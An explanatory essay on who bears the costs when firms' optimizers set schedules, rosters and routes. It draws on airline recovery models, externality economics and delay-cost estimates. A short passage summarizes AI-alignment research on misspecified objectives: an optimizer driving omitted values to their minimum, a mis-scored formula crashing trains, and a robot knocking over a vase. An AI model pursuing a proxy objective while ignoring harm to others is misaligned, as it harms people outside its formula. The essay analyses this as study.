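# Whose interests a firm's optimizer serves when other people bear the costs

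## What does an optimizer count, and who can be left out?

Mathematical optimization is a way of choosing among many possible decisions by giving each one a score and searching for the best. Airlines use it to rebuild their schedules after a storm, hospitals to draw up nurses' rosters, ride-hailing companies to match drivers with passengers, and parcel carriers to route their vans. The method came to prominence during the Second World War, when, as Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, recount, mathematicians in the United States and the Soviet Union applied it to problems from wood production to the allocation of air forces. Some of the software now acts before anyone asks the people concerned: American Airlines' automated rebooking system had been running for three years by August 2026, according to Elliott (2026), in *Since when does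 an airline change your itinerary without asking?*

The firm that runs the software decides what goes into the score. The passengers, nurses, drivers and residents affected by the results usually have no part in that decision, and costs to them may count for little or nothing in the score.

The *optimizer* is the software that searches for a solution, and the *operator* is the firm or public body that deploys it and chooses its objective. *Decision variables* are the values the optimizer can set. A nurse roster has one for each combination of nurse, day and shift, equal to 1 if the nurse works that shift and 0 if not. The *objective function* is the formula that turns a complete set of these values into a single number, which the optimizer makes as small (or as large) as it can. A *hard constraint* is a rule that every acceptable solution must satisfy, such as that no nurse works two shifts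 at once. A *soft constraint* is a rule that the optimizer may break at a stated penalty. For example, refusing a nurse's request for a day off might add 10 points to the score. The size of the penalty is a *weight*, which sets how much one term counts relative to the others. If a refused request adds 10 points and an hour of agency staffing adds 40, the optimizer will refuse three requests to avoid one agency hour, but not five.

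### A held flight

In an invented example, an evening flight is ready to leave, but 12 of its passengers are still in the air on a late inbound plane. Holding the flight would cost the airline €1,000. If it leaves on time, the 12 miss it and spend the night at the airport, which costs the airline €60 per passenger and each passenger €150 in lost time and spoiled plans. In this first version of the example, the people already on board lose nothing by waiting.

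| | Cost to the airline | Cost to the 12 passengers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the flight | €1,000 | €0 | €1,000 |
| Leave on time | €720 | €1,800 | €2,520 |

If the objective function contains only the airline's costs, leaving costs €720 and waiting costs €1,000, so the flight leaves. The airline and passengers together are then €1,520 worse off than if the flight had waited. The optimizer worked correctly, since it found the minimum of the formula it had.

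If the formula also counts the passengers' losses, multiplied by a weight *w*, leaving scores 720 + 1,800*w*, while the score for holding stays at 1,000. Holding wins once 1,800*w* exceeds 280, which happens at a weight of about 0.16. So holding wins even if the airline treats each euro its passengers lose as equal to only about 16 cents of its own money.

This result depends on who else is affected. Suppose 150 people are already seated and each would pay €10 to avoid the wait. Holding then costs €2,500 in total, against €2,520 for leaving, and the weight at which the optimizer holds, applied to both groups of passengers, rises to about 0.93. A formula that counted only the stranded passengers would be biased toward holding.

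### Why customers and employees count as third parties

Whether the 12 passengers are third parties depends on how an externality is defined. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, describes externalities as effects on people not directly involved in a transaction. That definition excludes the passengers, who chose the airline, paid it and have a contract with it. The economist George Stigler's definition, which AIER (2025) quotes, includes them, because it covers effects on someone "who was not a party to the decision", and nobody consulted the passengers about whether the plane should wait.

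The second definition fits optimizers better, because an optimizer makes thousands of decisions within existing relationships. *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (van de Poll, 2026) applies the same idea within a single firm, where one department may judge a reporting requirement by the information it receives and ignore the hours other departments spend on it. Here, a *third party* is anyone who bears costs of the optimizer's decisions without a say in its objective, including the operator's own customers and workers. An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision maker and that the decision maker does not take into account.

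*Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) makes the same distinction with a small example. A company assigns its staff to time slots at the water cooler to minimize waiting, which breaks up the conversations through which colleagues share ideas and come to trust each other. The paper classes the employees as external stakeholders, even though they work for the company, because the objective leaves out their goals and they had no direct influence on it.

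An economist might object that contracts take care of this. If the ticket obliged the airline to compensate passengers for their whole loss, the airline would bear the €150 itself and the flight would wait. Tirole (2000), in *Corporate Governance*, says economists usually assume, without stating it, that contracts or laws protect employees, customers and suppliers so well that the investors in control must take full account of their welfare. Tirole is not enthusiastic about firms that answer to everybody, but notes that no one has worked out the details of this argument. Magill, Quinzii and Rochet (2015), in *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation*, give a model in which it fails. A large firm can spend money to make a breakdown less likely. A breakdown would mean higher prices for its customers and lower wages for its workers, but the firm spends only up to the point where the last euro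 pays for itself in profit. It therefore spends too little, even though everyone deals with it through ordinary markets. The result depends on the firm being big enough to affect prices and wages, so it does not apply to a small firm in a crowded market.

However, some harms to third parties are what van de Poll calls trade-offs rather than externalities, because the decision-maker counted them but they were outweighed. If holding the flight cost €3,000, an airline that counted its passengers' losses in full would still leave and strand all 12. So being stranded by itself is poor evidence that the formula left out a passenger's losses.

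### Absent, underweighted or badly measured

A third party's cost can be left out because the formula has no term for it, as with the held flight at *w* = 0. Laufer and colleagues distinguish careless from deliberate omission. In their example, a shirt maker's optimizer minimizes the cost of textiles and recommends a new supplier with dangerous working conditions. The omission was careless if the designers did not know about the conditions and deliberate if they did. The formula is identical in both cases, so an outsider who obtained it could not tell which had happened.

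*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under fairly general conditions, in any final state where an optimizer settles, every attribute its formula omits is at its lowest possible level. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world, the formula includes only some of them, and all of them draw on a shared limited resource. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource to raise an included attribute and improve the score, so that state could not be the best available. In the paper's worked example, a content-recommendation system divides a user's attention among four goods (ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being) but optimizes only two. Whichever two it optimizes, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls.

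The proof concerns a designer who fails to state their own goals in full, but the mechanism works equally well when the missing attributes belong to somebody else. Slack between flights protects connections but uses up aircraft time, so an optimizer that counts only aircraft time has a reason to remove it. If a third party's interest doesn't compete for anything the formula counts, however, the proof gives no reason to expect the optimizer to harm it.

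A cost can also be in the formula at too low a weight. With *w* at 0.1 the on-time departure scores €900, still less than €1,000, and the plane goes. The airline could now say truthfully that its optimizer considers passengers' losses, and for these 12 people the outcome would be the same as at zero. (On some other evening, with a narrower gap between the two options, a weight of 0.1 might tip the balance.)

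Or the formula may include the cost at full weight but measure it poorly. Suppose the airline estimates passengers' losses from the complaints they file and gets €20 per passenger, when the true figure is €150. Leaving then scores €960, so the plane leaves again. Laufer and colleagues cite a real case from a study by Obermeyer and colleagues, in which a system helps to distribute health services to some 200 million Americans a year. Its designers trained it to predict patients' future health *costs* as a stand-in for their health *needs*. Black patients had historically had less access to care, and the system recommended extra help for too few of them.

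Searching for the best score tends to make measurement errors worse, because the search favors options that the formula overrates. Laufer and colleagues cite the finding that portfolio optimizers put too much money into the assets whose returns analysts have estimated least accurately. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example, with two trains at a junction whose switches have four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes the trains collide, at 0. If a formula matches the first three values exactly but puts the collision at 1.0, an optimizer that uses it will crash the trains. Neth had criticized Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for considering only formulas with attributes missing. The paper takes up this criticism and finds conditions under which a formula that responds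 to every attribute can still lead to disaster. Its proofs show that such formulas exist but don't establish how often an operator would write one.

### The gap in social benefit

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, short for "protective optimization technologies", put the problem in general form. Let θ stand for the settings of a system, *U*(θ) for its provider's utility and *B*(θ) for the true benefit to people and the environment. The provider works with its own version of that benefit, *B̂*(θ). The authors begin with an unusually well-meaning provider, one that tries to maximize *U* and *B̂* together. This leaves it with a *Pareto frontier*, the set of solutions in which no party's result can improve without worsening another's, and from that set it picks the solution with the highest *B̂*. Call this θ\*. Had the provider known the true *B*, the same procedure would have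 led to a possibly different solution, θ°. The externality is the gap

ΔB = B(θ\*) − B(θ°),

and it is harmful when negative.

In the held-flight case, *U* is −1,000 for holding and −720 for leaving, while *B* is 0 for holding and −1,800 for leaving. If *B̂* omits the 12 passengers, the two options tie on *B̂* and leaving is better on *U*, so leaving is the only option on the frontier. With the true *B*, both options are on the frontier and the well-meaning provider holds, so ΔB is −1,800.

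This yardstick is demanding. A negative ΔB measures what people lose compared with the most generous provider on the frontier, but it doesn't show whether the decision was wrong on balance. If holding cost €5,000, θ° would still be to hold and ΔB would still be −1,800, although holding would then waste €2,480 overall.

The formalism does help separate the causes of the gap. A provider may misjudge what its users need, or know its users well but have no information about anybody else. It may also have no incentive to care about *B*, and Kulynych and colleagues expect the gap to be larger in that case than when the provider is merely ignorant. Their bystander example is Leonia, a New Jersey town beside a bridge into New York City, which filled with rush-hour traffic when the navigation app Waze sent drivers through it to avoid the highway. The traffic affects residents whether or not they use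 Waze or work for it. The "protective technologies" of the title are ways for such people to push back without the provider's help. In the paper's simulation, the app starts routing cars through Leonia when highway traffic slows to about 31 miles per hour. If the town slows selected streets by up to 75%, the app doesn't do this until highway traffic slows to 19 miles per hour, but residents then have to drive on the slower streets too.

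### Choosing the objective is a moral choice

Someone has to choose both *B* and its weight, because the mathematics does not determine them. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that writing down an objective function is already a value judgement, since it involves deciding which effects count, in what units and how to trade them off against each other. They imagine a company board deciding what to do with its earnings. Without union representatives, the board pays dividends; with them, it spends more on wages. Either plan can be "optimal" for the goal behind it. Replacing "minimize" with "maximize" in any problem makes the worst decision the optimal one. Any decision can be the solution to some optimization problem if the options are narrow enough and the objective is chosen to suit, so calling a decision optimal without saying for what does nothing to justify it.

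An airline might answer that its job is to manage its own costs and leave the protection of passengers to the law. That may be right, but it is also a moral position about who owes what to whom, and the airline acts on it by giving passengers' costs a weight of zero in its optimizer. Laufer and colleagues claim that the people who make such choices are answerable for them, not that the choices are always bad.

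### Three ways in

Nokhiz and colleagues write out the ways harm to others can enter the calculation. The operator can add a term to the objective, so that the optimizer minimizes *f*(x) + γE(x), where *f* is the operator's own cost, *E* is the harm to others and γ is the weight on that harm. A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine several aims, though not the only one. In the held-flight case, γ is *w*, and the optimizer holds the plane if *w* is above 0.16.

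A constraint, by contrast, gives the optimizer no reason to do better than the rule requires. If a rule forbids the airline to strand more than ten connecting passengers when a short wait would let them board, the flight waits for 12 whatever the cost, but does not wait for ten. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a housing developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilized flats and builds exactly that number. Constraints suit standards such as minimum safety, where, as van de Poll puts it, gains elsewhere cannot compensate for a shortfall. For other aims, the choice of which to maximize and which to constrain can change the outcome. A private bus company that maximizes profit subject to a minimum level of access may run a very different network from a public agency that maximizes access subject to a budget, even though both care about access and money.

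The remaining route is a payment that the firm must make, which Nokhiz and colleagues write as a tax *T*(x) added to the operator's cost. If the airline owed each stranded passenger €25, leaving would cost it €1,020 and the flight would wait. Mathematically, this looks much like a weighted term, since both add a number to the same sum. But the operator sets γ and can lower it whenever it likes, while a payment fixed by law or contract is money it owes and stays in the sum however little it values its passengers' interests. The €60 a head that the airline already bears has the same effect, whatever its origin. If that figure were €84, the optimizer would have held the flight without any term for the passengers.

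## When does a firm's own interest protect other people?

The airline in the example would have held its flight if each stranded passenger had cost it €84 instead of €60. Lost future business could make up the €24 difference. Suppose one in ten stranded passengers switches to a competitor after a night at the airport, and each who leaves would otherwise have brought the airline €240 in future profit. The airline then loses an average of another €24 per stranded passenger. If its optimizer includes that loss, the airline holds the flight, even though the formula has no term for what the passengers suffer.

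Passengers do seem to react this way. *The behavioral consequences of repeated flight delays* (2012) tracked a major airline's customers over time and found that those who had experienced delays flew less afterwards than those who had not. The effect was stronger among members of the frequent-flyer program, rose more than proportionally with the number of delays, and did not fade with time. Workers can leave too, so a hospital whose nurses hate their rosters may have to pay more to fill its shifts.

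Customers also share in the gains from efficiency. *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall 2026) cites an estimate by Cohen and colleagues that for every dollar riders spent on UberX, they gained $1.60 beyond what they paid. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing* (Castillo 2025) compares uniform pricing with Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when demand outruns supply. Surge pricing made riders better off by 3.57% of gross revenue, and riders at every income level gained. Drivers lost 0.98%, so a pricing system with a net benefit can still leave one group worse off.

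Where harm remains, the law can forbid it or put a price on it. This is arguably better than asking an airline's unelected schedulers to decide how much noise a village should put up with.

Economic theory supports the idea that a firm's own interest protects other people, but under strong assumptions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) summarizes the first welfare theorem. In perfectly competitive markets where people can trade everything, including effects on third parties, voluntary trade reaches an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. But even this ideal outcome gives a low weight to the interests of anyone who started with little.

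### One objective or several

The economist Michael Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argues against asking firms to serve several groups at once. He holds that it is logically impossible to maximize in more than one dimension, so purposeful behavior requires an objective with a single value. In the held-flight case, waiting is best for the connecting passengers and leaving keeps the airline's costs lowest, so an instruction to do the best for both doesn't settle which to choose. Such an instruction also leaves managers answerable to no one, because they can defend either decision by pointing to the group that gained. Jensen wants each firm to maximize its total market value, which on the standard economic account also maximizes social welfare "in the absence of externalities and monopoly".

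Jensen's logical point is correct, but it rules out only refusing to choose a weight. An airline can give its passengers' losses a weight and still have a usable objective, because the score 720 + 1,800*w* is a single number for any value of *w*. The worry about accountability is harder to answer. Owners can check a profit figure, but they can't easily tell whether a manager who set *w* at 0.5 did so for the passengers' sake or to excuse a bad year. Fixing the weight in advance would help with this. The welfare claim also excludes externalities and monopoly, the cases where third parties most need protection.

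Stakeholder theorists hold that managers owe something to everyone who can affect the firm or is affected by it. Freeman, Wicks and Parmar (2004) defend this view in *Stakeholder Theory and "The Corporate Objective Revisited"* against Sundaram and Inkpen, whose case is much like Jensen's. They argue that the world is too complex for managers to trace how every decision affects the share price, and that a manager whose only duty is to make money will find it easier to excuse harm to workers or suppliers. They also think that aiming directly at profit may be a poor way to get it. Sundaram and Inkpen reply in *Stakeholder Theory and "The Corporate Objective Revisited": A Reply* (2004) that stakeholder theorists criticize the shareholder view without offering an alternative that evidence could support.

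Appealing to managers' judgment doesn't help much when an optimizer makes the decisions. A board can weigh its obligations case by case, but software that rebooks passengers overnight needs them expressed as numbers. Freeman and colleagues also want managers to resolve conflicts so that stakeholders don't leave the deal or turn to politics. This reasoning gives a firm little reason to attend to people who can do neither.

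### Taxing the harm or bargaining over it

In *The Economics of Welfare*, the English economist Arthur Pigou distinguishes the private net product of an investment, which the investor receives, from its social net product, which includes the effects on everyone else. A factory whose smoke dirties a town's washing, for example, pays nothing for the damage. When rabbits from one landowner's game reserve spread onto a neighbor's fields, the neighbor usually bears the loss, but if the two are landlord and tenant, they can adjust the rent to account for it. Changing a contract between two people can't repair harm to someone outside it, so Pigou proposes that the state tax activities that cause such harm. One of his examples is Britain's petrol duty, which helped pay for the roads that cars wore out.

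If the state charged the airline €150 for each passenger it stranded, leaving would cost it €2,520 and the plane would wait. But the state would have to know the €150 figure and consider the costs to everyone involved. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objects that harm is reciprocal, since protecting one party imposes a cost on another. An airline charged only for stranding passengers would hold the plane even if the delay cost the people already on board far more than it saved the passengers it waited for.

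Coase's alternative is to let the parties bargain. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and adding a third steer destroys another $3 worth of crops a year. If the rancher must compensate the farmer, keeping the third steer costs $3. If the rancher owes nothing, the farmer would pay up to $3 to be rid of it, and a rancher who keeps it gives up that money. Either way, the rancher keeps the third steer only if it earns more than $3 beyond its other costs. If bargaining is free, the liability rule therefore affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

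Such a bargain is possible for the held flight in the earlier version, where nobody on board minds waiting. Waiting costs the airline €280 more than leaving. If each of the 12 passengers offered €24, the airline would gain €8 and each passenger would be €126 better off. But the passengers are in the air, may not know one another, and would have to agree within minutes about a decision they may not know anyone is making. Coase himself calls it very unrealistic to assume that bargaining costs nothing, because people must find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it.

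These costs grow with the number of people. Suppose noise from a parcel company's routes does €2 of harm a year to each of 10,000 residents, and the company could avoid this for €5,000. The residents lose €20,000 in total, so both sides could gain from a deal. But if joining the negotiation takes €5 worth of each resident's time, nobody has a reason to join. Even if joining took no time, each resident would do best to let the neighbors pay and enjoy the quiet anyway. Residents who live far apart, or don't know that one company's software is sending the vans, won't start negotiating.

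Coase thought regulation was most likely to help in cases like this, where many people are involved, but he warned that it has its own costs and that doing nothing is sometimes best. According to Econlib's *Arthur Cecil Pigou*, most economists still prefer Pigou's taxes to government standards for dealing with pollution.

### What the formula leaves unsaid

Bargaining and taxes both require someone to specify the harm. Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, compare the objectives people give to AI systems with contracts. A complete contract would state the reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because the parties fail to foresee some circumstances, find it too expensive to write terms for others, and leave out things that a court couldn't verify. People who design objectives for AI systems face much the same difficulties.

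Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. The reward doesn't depend on what happens to a vase in the robot's path, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract doesn't cover vases either walks around it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to terms that courts and customs add to human contracts. The mover might have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed. Similarly, a human airline dispatcher told to minimize costs might still hold the door for a child traveling alone, while an optimizer with the same instructions would not. Courts and newspapers can punish the airline afterwards, but this changes the software's decisions only if someone at the airline changes the software.

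Listing the missing norms in advance wouldn't solve the problem, because they depend on context. For example, the vase matters little if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients. The paper conjectures that AI systems will need ways to consult norms outside their own objectives, but doesn't show how to build them.

What the optimizer leaves out can hurt the firm as well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that strong rewards for what an employer can measure pull effort away from what it can't. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving. An airline whose optimizer counts tonight's costs but not next year's bookings may drive away passengers it wants to keep.

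### Four conditions

Without legal action, a harm costs the firm money only if several things happen. The person has to notice the harm, trace it to the firm and leave (or buy less) as a result, and the firm has to lose money when they go. Let *v* be the probability that the person notices, *t* the probability that someone who notices blames the firm, *e* the probability that someone who blames the firm leaves because of it, and *L* the profit the firm then loses, including business from others who hear the story. The firm's expected loss per person is

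*v* × *t* × *e* × *L*,

and its own interest protects the person if this is more than it saves by harming them.

In the example that opened this section, *v* and *t* were both 1, *e* was 0.1 and *L* was €240, so the product was €24. If only half the passengers blamed the airline and the rest blamed the weather, the product would fall to €12 and the plane would leave. If any of the four is zero, the product is zero. Researchers could estimate each of them, so the conditions are testable.

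The formula does not include the size of the harm, which matters only if people who suffer more are more likely to leave or do the firm more damage when they leave. For example, if two passengers will both book with the airline again, one who misses a funeral counts no more than one who misses a dinner.

A repeat flyer comes closest to meeting all four conditions. The delay is obvious, the airline's name is on the ticket, and frequent flyers bring in a lot of business. Whether they can switch airlines depends on the route. *Airline delays, congestion internalization and non-price spillover effects of low cost carrier entry* (2024) reviews three earlier studies that linked more competition on a route to better service quality, with punctuality as a key measure. *Reductions in Competition Increase Airline Flight Delays and Cancellations*, a 2014 report by the U.S. Department of Transportation's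 Office of Inspector General, reached a similar conclusion.

A nurse in a town with one hospital sees a bad roster and knows who issued it, but may have to move house to escape it. *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (Prager and Schmitt, 2021) found that wage growth slowed for workers with industry-specific skills after hospital mergers that greatly increased local concentration. Strong unions softened the effect. LaPointe's *Hospital Mergers Slow Wage Growth for Skilled Workers, Nurses* reported that, in an earlier version of the study, the slowdown for nursing and pharmacy workers was 1.7 percentage points a year. This is evidence about pay rather than rosters, but a hospital that can hold down wages without losing its nurses can probably also ignore their requests for days off.

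A ride-hailing driver can leave easily, and many already use several apps. But drivers may not notice the harm, since they don't know about better trips that the app gave to someone else. The platform may also lose little when a driver leaves, because others are ready to step in. Hall reports that when Uber raises fares, drivers work more hours, spend more time idle and earn about the same per hour. Because drivers adjust their hours in this way, a platform that cut pay sharply would lose many hours of driving. This gives drivers some protection, but it mainly helps those with good alternatives. Castillo finds that surge pricing does the most harm to drivers who work long hours, especially women.

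A pedestrian hit by a hurrying driver may not know which app sent the driver and, not being a customer, can't respond by leaving the platform. Riders would have to leave on the pedestrian's behalf. Ride-hailing doesn't necessarily make streets more dangerous. Hall cites a review by Cairncross and colleagues in which the average effect on traffic deaths was close to zero, and a study by Anderson and Davis that found 5.2% fewer deaths in the areas of the United States where ride-hailing operates. But the platform earns nothing by preventing a death. Unless the law or bad publicity makes crashes expensive for the platform, nothing leads an optimizer that serves only the platform's interest to choose the safer of two equally profitable ways to dispatch drivers.

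## What do airlines' recovery systems count when flights are disrupted?

When an airline strands a repeat flyer, it loses money immediately and may lose bookings later. But these losses can affect decisions on the day of the disruption only if the software that repairs the schedule includes them in its formula early enough.

### Aircraft, then crew, then passengers

When a storm closes a hub airport for two hours, planes, crews and passengers end up in the wrong places. Airlines call fixing this *recovery*. Controllers usually start with the aircraft, deciding which flights to cancel, when the others will leave and which plane will fly each one. Giving a flight a different plane from the one planned, called a *swap*, can keep one late arrival from delaying the next departure. They then look for pilots and cabin crew who are in the right place, qualified for the aircraft and still within their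 legal working hours. Last, the airline rebooks passengers with broken itineraries into whatever seats remain.

By the time passengers are rebooked, the aircraft and crew decisions have settled most of what matters to them. Suppose one repair to the aircraft schedule costs $1,000 in swaps and breaks no connections, while another costs $500 and makes 40 passengers miss theirs. A program that counts only aircraft costs picks the cheaper repair. The rebooking program may then find those passengers the best available seats, but it can't change the repair. If most flights are nearly full, some of the 40 will wait until the next day.

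The order is partly due to limited computing time. Marla, Vaaben and Barnhart (2011), in *Integrated Disruption Management and Flight Planning to Trade off Delays and Fuel*, first wrote a model that repaired the aircraft schedule and rebooked passengers together. After five minutes it was still producing expensive solutions, and controllers often need an answer sooner. They therefore switched to a simpler model, which assumes that passengers who miss a connection take the next available one. Even this version had around 200,000 variables and 200,000 constraints.

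The crew step can also fail. In late December 2022 a winter storm disrupted airlines across the United States. Most recovered within days, but Southwest Airlines canceled about 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers. Southwest had planes and crews available, but its crew-scheduling software could not match them fast enough. Each wave of cancellations left more crews in the wrong places and made the latest plan obsolete. Schedulers had to assign crews by hand, while pilots and flight attendants waited on the phone for hours to report where they were. Giving more weight to passengers' losses would not have helped, because the software couldn't produce any workable plan.

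The collapse cost Southwest more than $1 billion, so better software would have served the airline as well as its passengers. In December 2023 the U.S. Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million civil penalty on Southwest for inadequate customer service, late notifications and slow refunds. The department credited most of this to Southwest for compensating passengers, and the airline owed the Treasury the remaining $35 million in installments. Two years later the department waived the last $11 million, giving Southwest credit for investing in its operations center.

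### The prices in the formula

A typical recovery formula adds up what each possible repair would cost the airline:

minimize Σ_f (F_f + S_f + D_f + K_f) + Σ_f C_f z_f + Σ_p c_p n_p λ_p.

The first sum covers the flights that operate. For each flight *f*, *F* is the cost of extra fuel, *S* the cost of a swap, *D* the cost of leaving late and *K* the cost of crew overtime or reserve crews. In the cancellation term, *z* is 1 if the airline cancels the flight and 0 if it doesn't, and *C* is the cost of canceling. The final sum covers passengers. Each itinerary *p* has *n* passengers, λ is 1 if a cancellation or missed connection breaks the itinerary and 0 if not, and *c* is the airline's cost per passenger on a broken itinerary. Legal limits, such as the US rule on long tarmac waits, can be hard constraints.

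Marla and colleagues use this formula without the crew term. They charge $10 for each minute a flight leaves late, $500 for a swap between planes of the same type, $1,000 for a swap between related types and $20,000 for a cancellation. They also charge $457.80 for each passenger whose itinerary is broken. To get that figure, they multiply an average wait of seven hours by the airline's own estimate that a delayed passenger costs it $1.09 a minute, including rebooking and lost goodwill.

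At these prices, holding a flight for ten minutes costs $100, and saving 12 connections is worth almost $5,500. But in the paper's baseline, which represents conventional recovery, the price of a broken itinerary is zero. Holding the flight then costs $100 and gains nothing, so the flight leaves. The baseline leaves out even what a missed connection costs the airline itself, whereas the airline in the held-flight example counted the €60 it would have to spend on each stranded passenger.

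The optimizer also measures delay to passengers already on board poorly, because it charges $10 a minute whether the plane carries 20 people or 200. At $1.09 per passenger per minute, delaying 150 people would cost the airline about $164 a minute. A ten-minute hold would then need to save four connections to pay for itself, whereas at $10 a minute, saving one is enough. The simulator used to judge each solution does count the delay to these passengers, so its results can differ from the optimizer's score.

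### Hard, soft and internalised costs

To set a price for a delayed passenger, an airline has to decide which consequences to count. The University of Westminster's *The cost of passenger delay to airlines in Europe* (2015) divides them into three types. *Hard* costs are measurable expenses for the airline, such as rebooking, meals, hotel rooms and compensation. *Soft* costs are revenue it loses because unhappy passengers go elsewhere. *Internalised* costs stay with the passenger, who may lose a business deal by arriving late for a meeting or miss half of a wedding. (Economists use "internalize" for the reverse, making the firm bear a cost.)

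An airline that wants to minimize its own costs can include hard and soft costs in its optimizer, but it has no reason to include internalised costs, which passengers bear themselves. Under EU law, some of a passenger's loss can become a hard cost, but only when the airline pays compensation. Soft costs are easier to leave out than hard ones because the airline gets no bill when a passenger books with a competitor.

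The university's base estimates for an Airbus A320, a common short-haul jet, are in 2014 euros:

| Delay | Hard cost | Soft cost | Total passenger cost to the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | €290 | €19 | €310 |
| 60 minutes | €3,450 | €590 | €4,030 |
| 180 minutes | €24,480 | €2,460 | €26,940 |
| 300 minutes | €60,910 | €4,110 | €65,020 |

A 180-minute delay is three times as long as a 60-minute delay but costs the airline nearly seven times as much. An optimizer that uses a flat cost per minute will therefore do too little to prevent the longest delays.

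The estimates are rough. The university says soft costs often dominate the economics of lateness, yet they make up only about 15% of its total for a one-hour delay and 9% for a three-hour delay. It found almost no published figures on which to base its soft-cost estimates. To check its hard costs, it also estimated them from passengers' legal entitlements. For an A320 five hours late, this second method gave only about a fifth of the university's earlier estimate, partly because of the curve the university had fitted to the data. The university kept its original approach because airlines' feedback over several years had supported it.

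Soft costs also give some passengers more weight than others. In the study of repeated delays described earlier, members of the frequent-flyer program took 0.58 fewer trips after one delay, while non-members took 0.17 fewer. An airline that estimated soft costs accurately would try harder to save a member's connection than a non-member's, even if both had equally important reasons to travel.

Four months later, *European airline delay cost reference values* (Cook and Tanner, 2015) presented the university's final figures, which add crew, maintenance and other costs. An A320 held at the gate costs its airline €4,590 after an hour and €28,620 after three, so costs related to passengers account for most of the total. Including the later flights that the delay disrupts raises these figures to €8,350 and €58,420, so an optimizer that treated each flight separately would miss about half of the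 cost. No full replacement for these figures seems to have appeared. IATA, the airlines' trade association, still used them, adjusted for American conditions, in *Air Traffic Control Delays in the US* (2026).

Internalised costs can also be roughly estimated in money. *Passenger value of time*, by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, lists European values of €20.47 an hour for personal travel and €49.98 for business travel, in 2022 prices. At those rates, an hour's delay costs 150 passengers about €3,100 if all are on personal trips and €7,500 if all are on business. Both figures are of the same order as the airline's €4,030. Official British and French values range from €8.60 for British leisure travelers to €83.50 for French business travelers, and the value of an hour rises as the delay grows.

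### Who bears the cost of delay?

Ball, Barnhart and colleagues (2010) estimated in *Total Delay Impact Study* that US flight delays in 2007 cost airlines $8.3 billion and passengers $16.7 billion, which puts two-thirds of the combined cost on passengers. They estimated that people who avoided flying because of delays lost another $3.9 billion, and the wider economy lost $4.0 billion. In *Data & Statistics*, Airlines for America, the US airlines' association, cites a later estimate of $33 billion for 2019, almost the same total as for 2007.

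Other estimates put most of the cost on airlines. Congress's Joint Economic Committee, also looking at 2007, estimated that delays cost airlines $19.1 billion and passengers $12.1 billion. IATA examined only delays caused by air traffic control between 2015 and 2025, excluding weather and runway problems.

| Estimate | Cost to airlines | Cost to passengers | Passengers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues, 2007 | $8.3 billion | $16.7 billion | 67% |
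| Joint Economic Committee, 2007 | $19.1 billion | $12.1 billion | 39% |
| IATA, air traffic control delays, 2015–2025 | $9.2 billion | $1.7 billion | 16% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts as a passenger's delay. If a flight lands 40 minutes late, flight statistics record 40 minutes for everyone on board, but a passenger who misses the day's last connection may arrive 14 hours late. Someone whose flight is cancelled can lose a day, which adds nothing to the average flight delay. NEXTOR (2019), the university consortium that led the 2010 study, points out that the committee's estimate omitted cancellations and missed connections. IATA's omits knock-on delays to passengers and the extra time airlines build into their schedules.

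That extra time, called *schedule buffer*, accounts for $3.7 billion of the airlines' cost in the 2010 study. It makes flights look punctual, but passengers still spend the time traveling. The study's airline figure is uncertain, since a different method produced a total as high as $13 billion.

Recovery software has the same measurement problem. An optimizer that minimizes total flight delay counts a 30-minute delay the same whether everyone on board is going home or half of them have a connection in 25 minutes. It also doesn't account for how full the next flight is, which determines how long a stranded passenger will wait.

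### Flying faster to save connections

Marla and colleagues tested what would change if an airline's software counted missed connections and could also adjust the speed of long-haul flights. A faster flight burns more fuel but may land in time for passengers to connect. The airline, a major European carrier with about 250 flights a day, normally chose speeds using a fixed ratio between the cost of time and the cost of fuel. Pilots could speed up when they were late, but only to a set limit.

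The paper gives the figures for one long-haul flight that left an hour late:

| Flight time | Fuel | Passenger-related cost to the airline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 minutes (about normal speed) | $53,776 | $103,337 | $157,113 |
| 442 minutes (the airline's limit) | $55,962 | $102,010 | $157,972 |
| 431 minutes | $58,401 | $42,715 | $101,116 |
| 424 minutes | $61,651 | $38,362 | $100,013 |

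At the airline's limit, the flight burned another $2,186 of fuel and still arrived too late for most of the connections. Arriving 11 minutes earlier saved many of those connections and cut the total cost by more than a third. The best speed depends on who is connecting that day, which the airline's fixed ratio could not reflect.

In 60 scenarios based on the airline's delays in June and July 2008, the new approach reduced the number of passengers with broken itineraries by 66–83%, weighted by how often each kind of disruption occurred. The long-haul fleet burned about 0.15% more fuel, but the airline's total costs fell by 5.7–5.9%.

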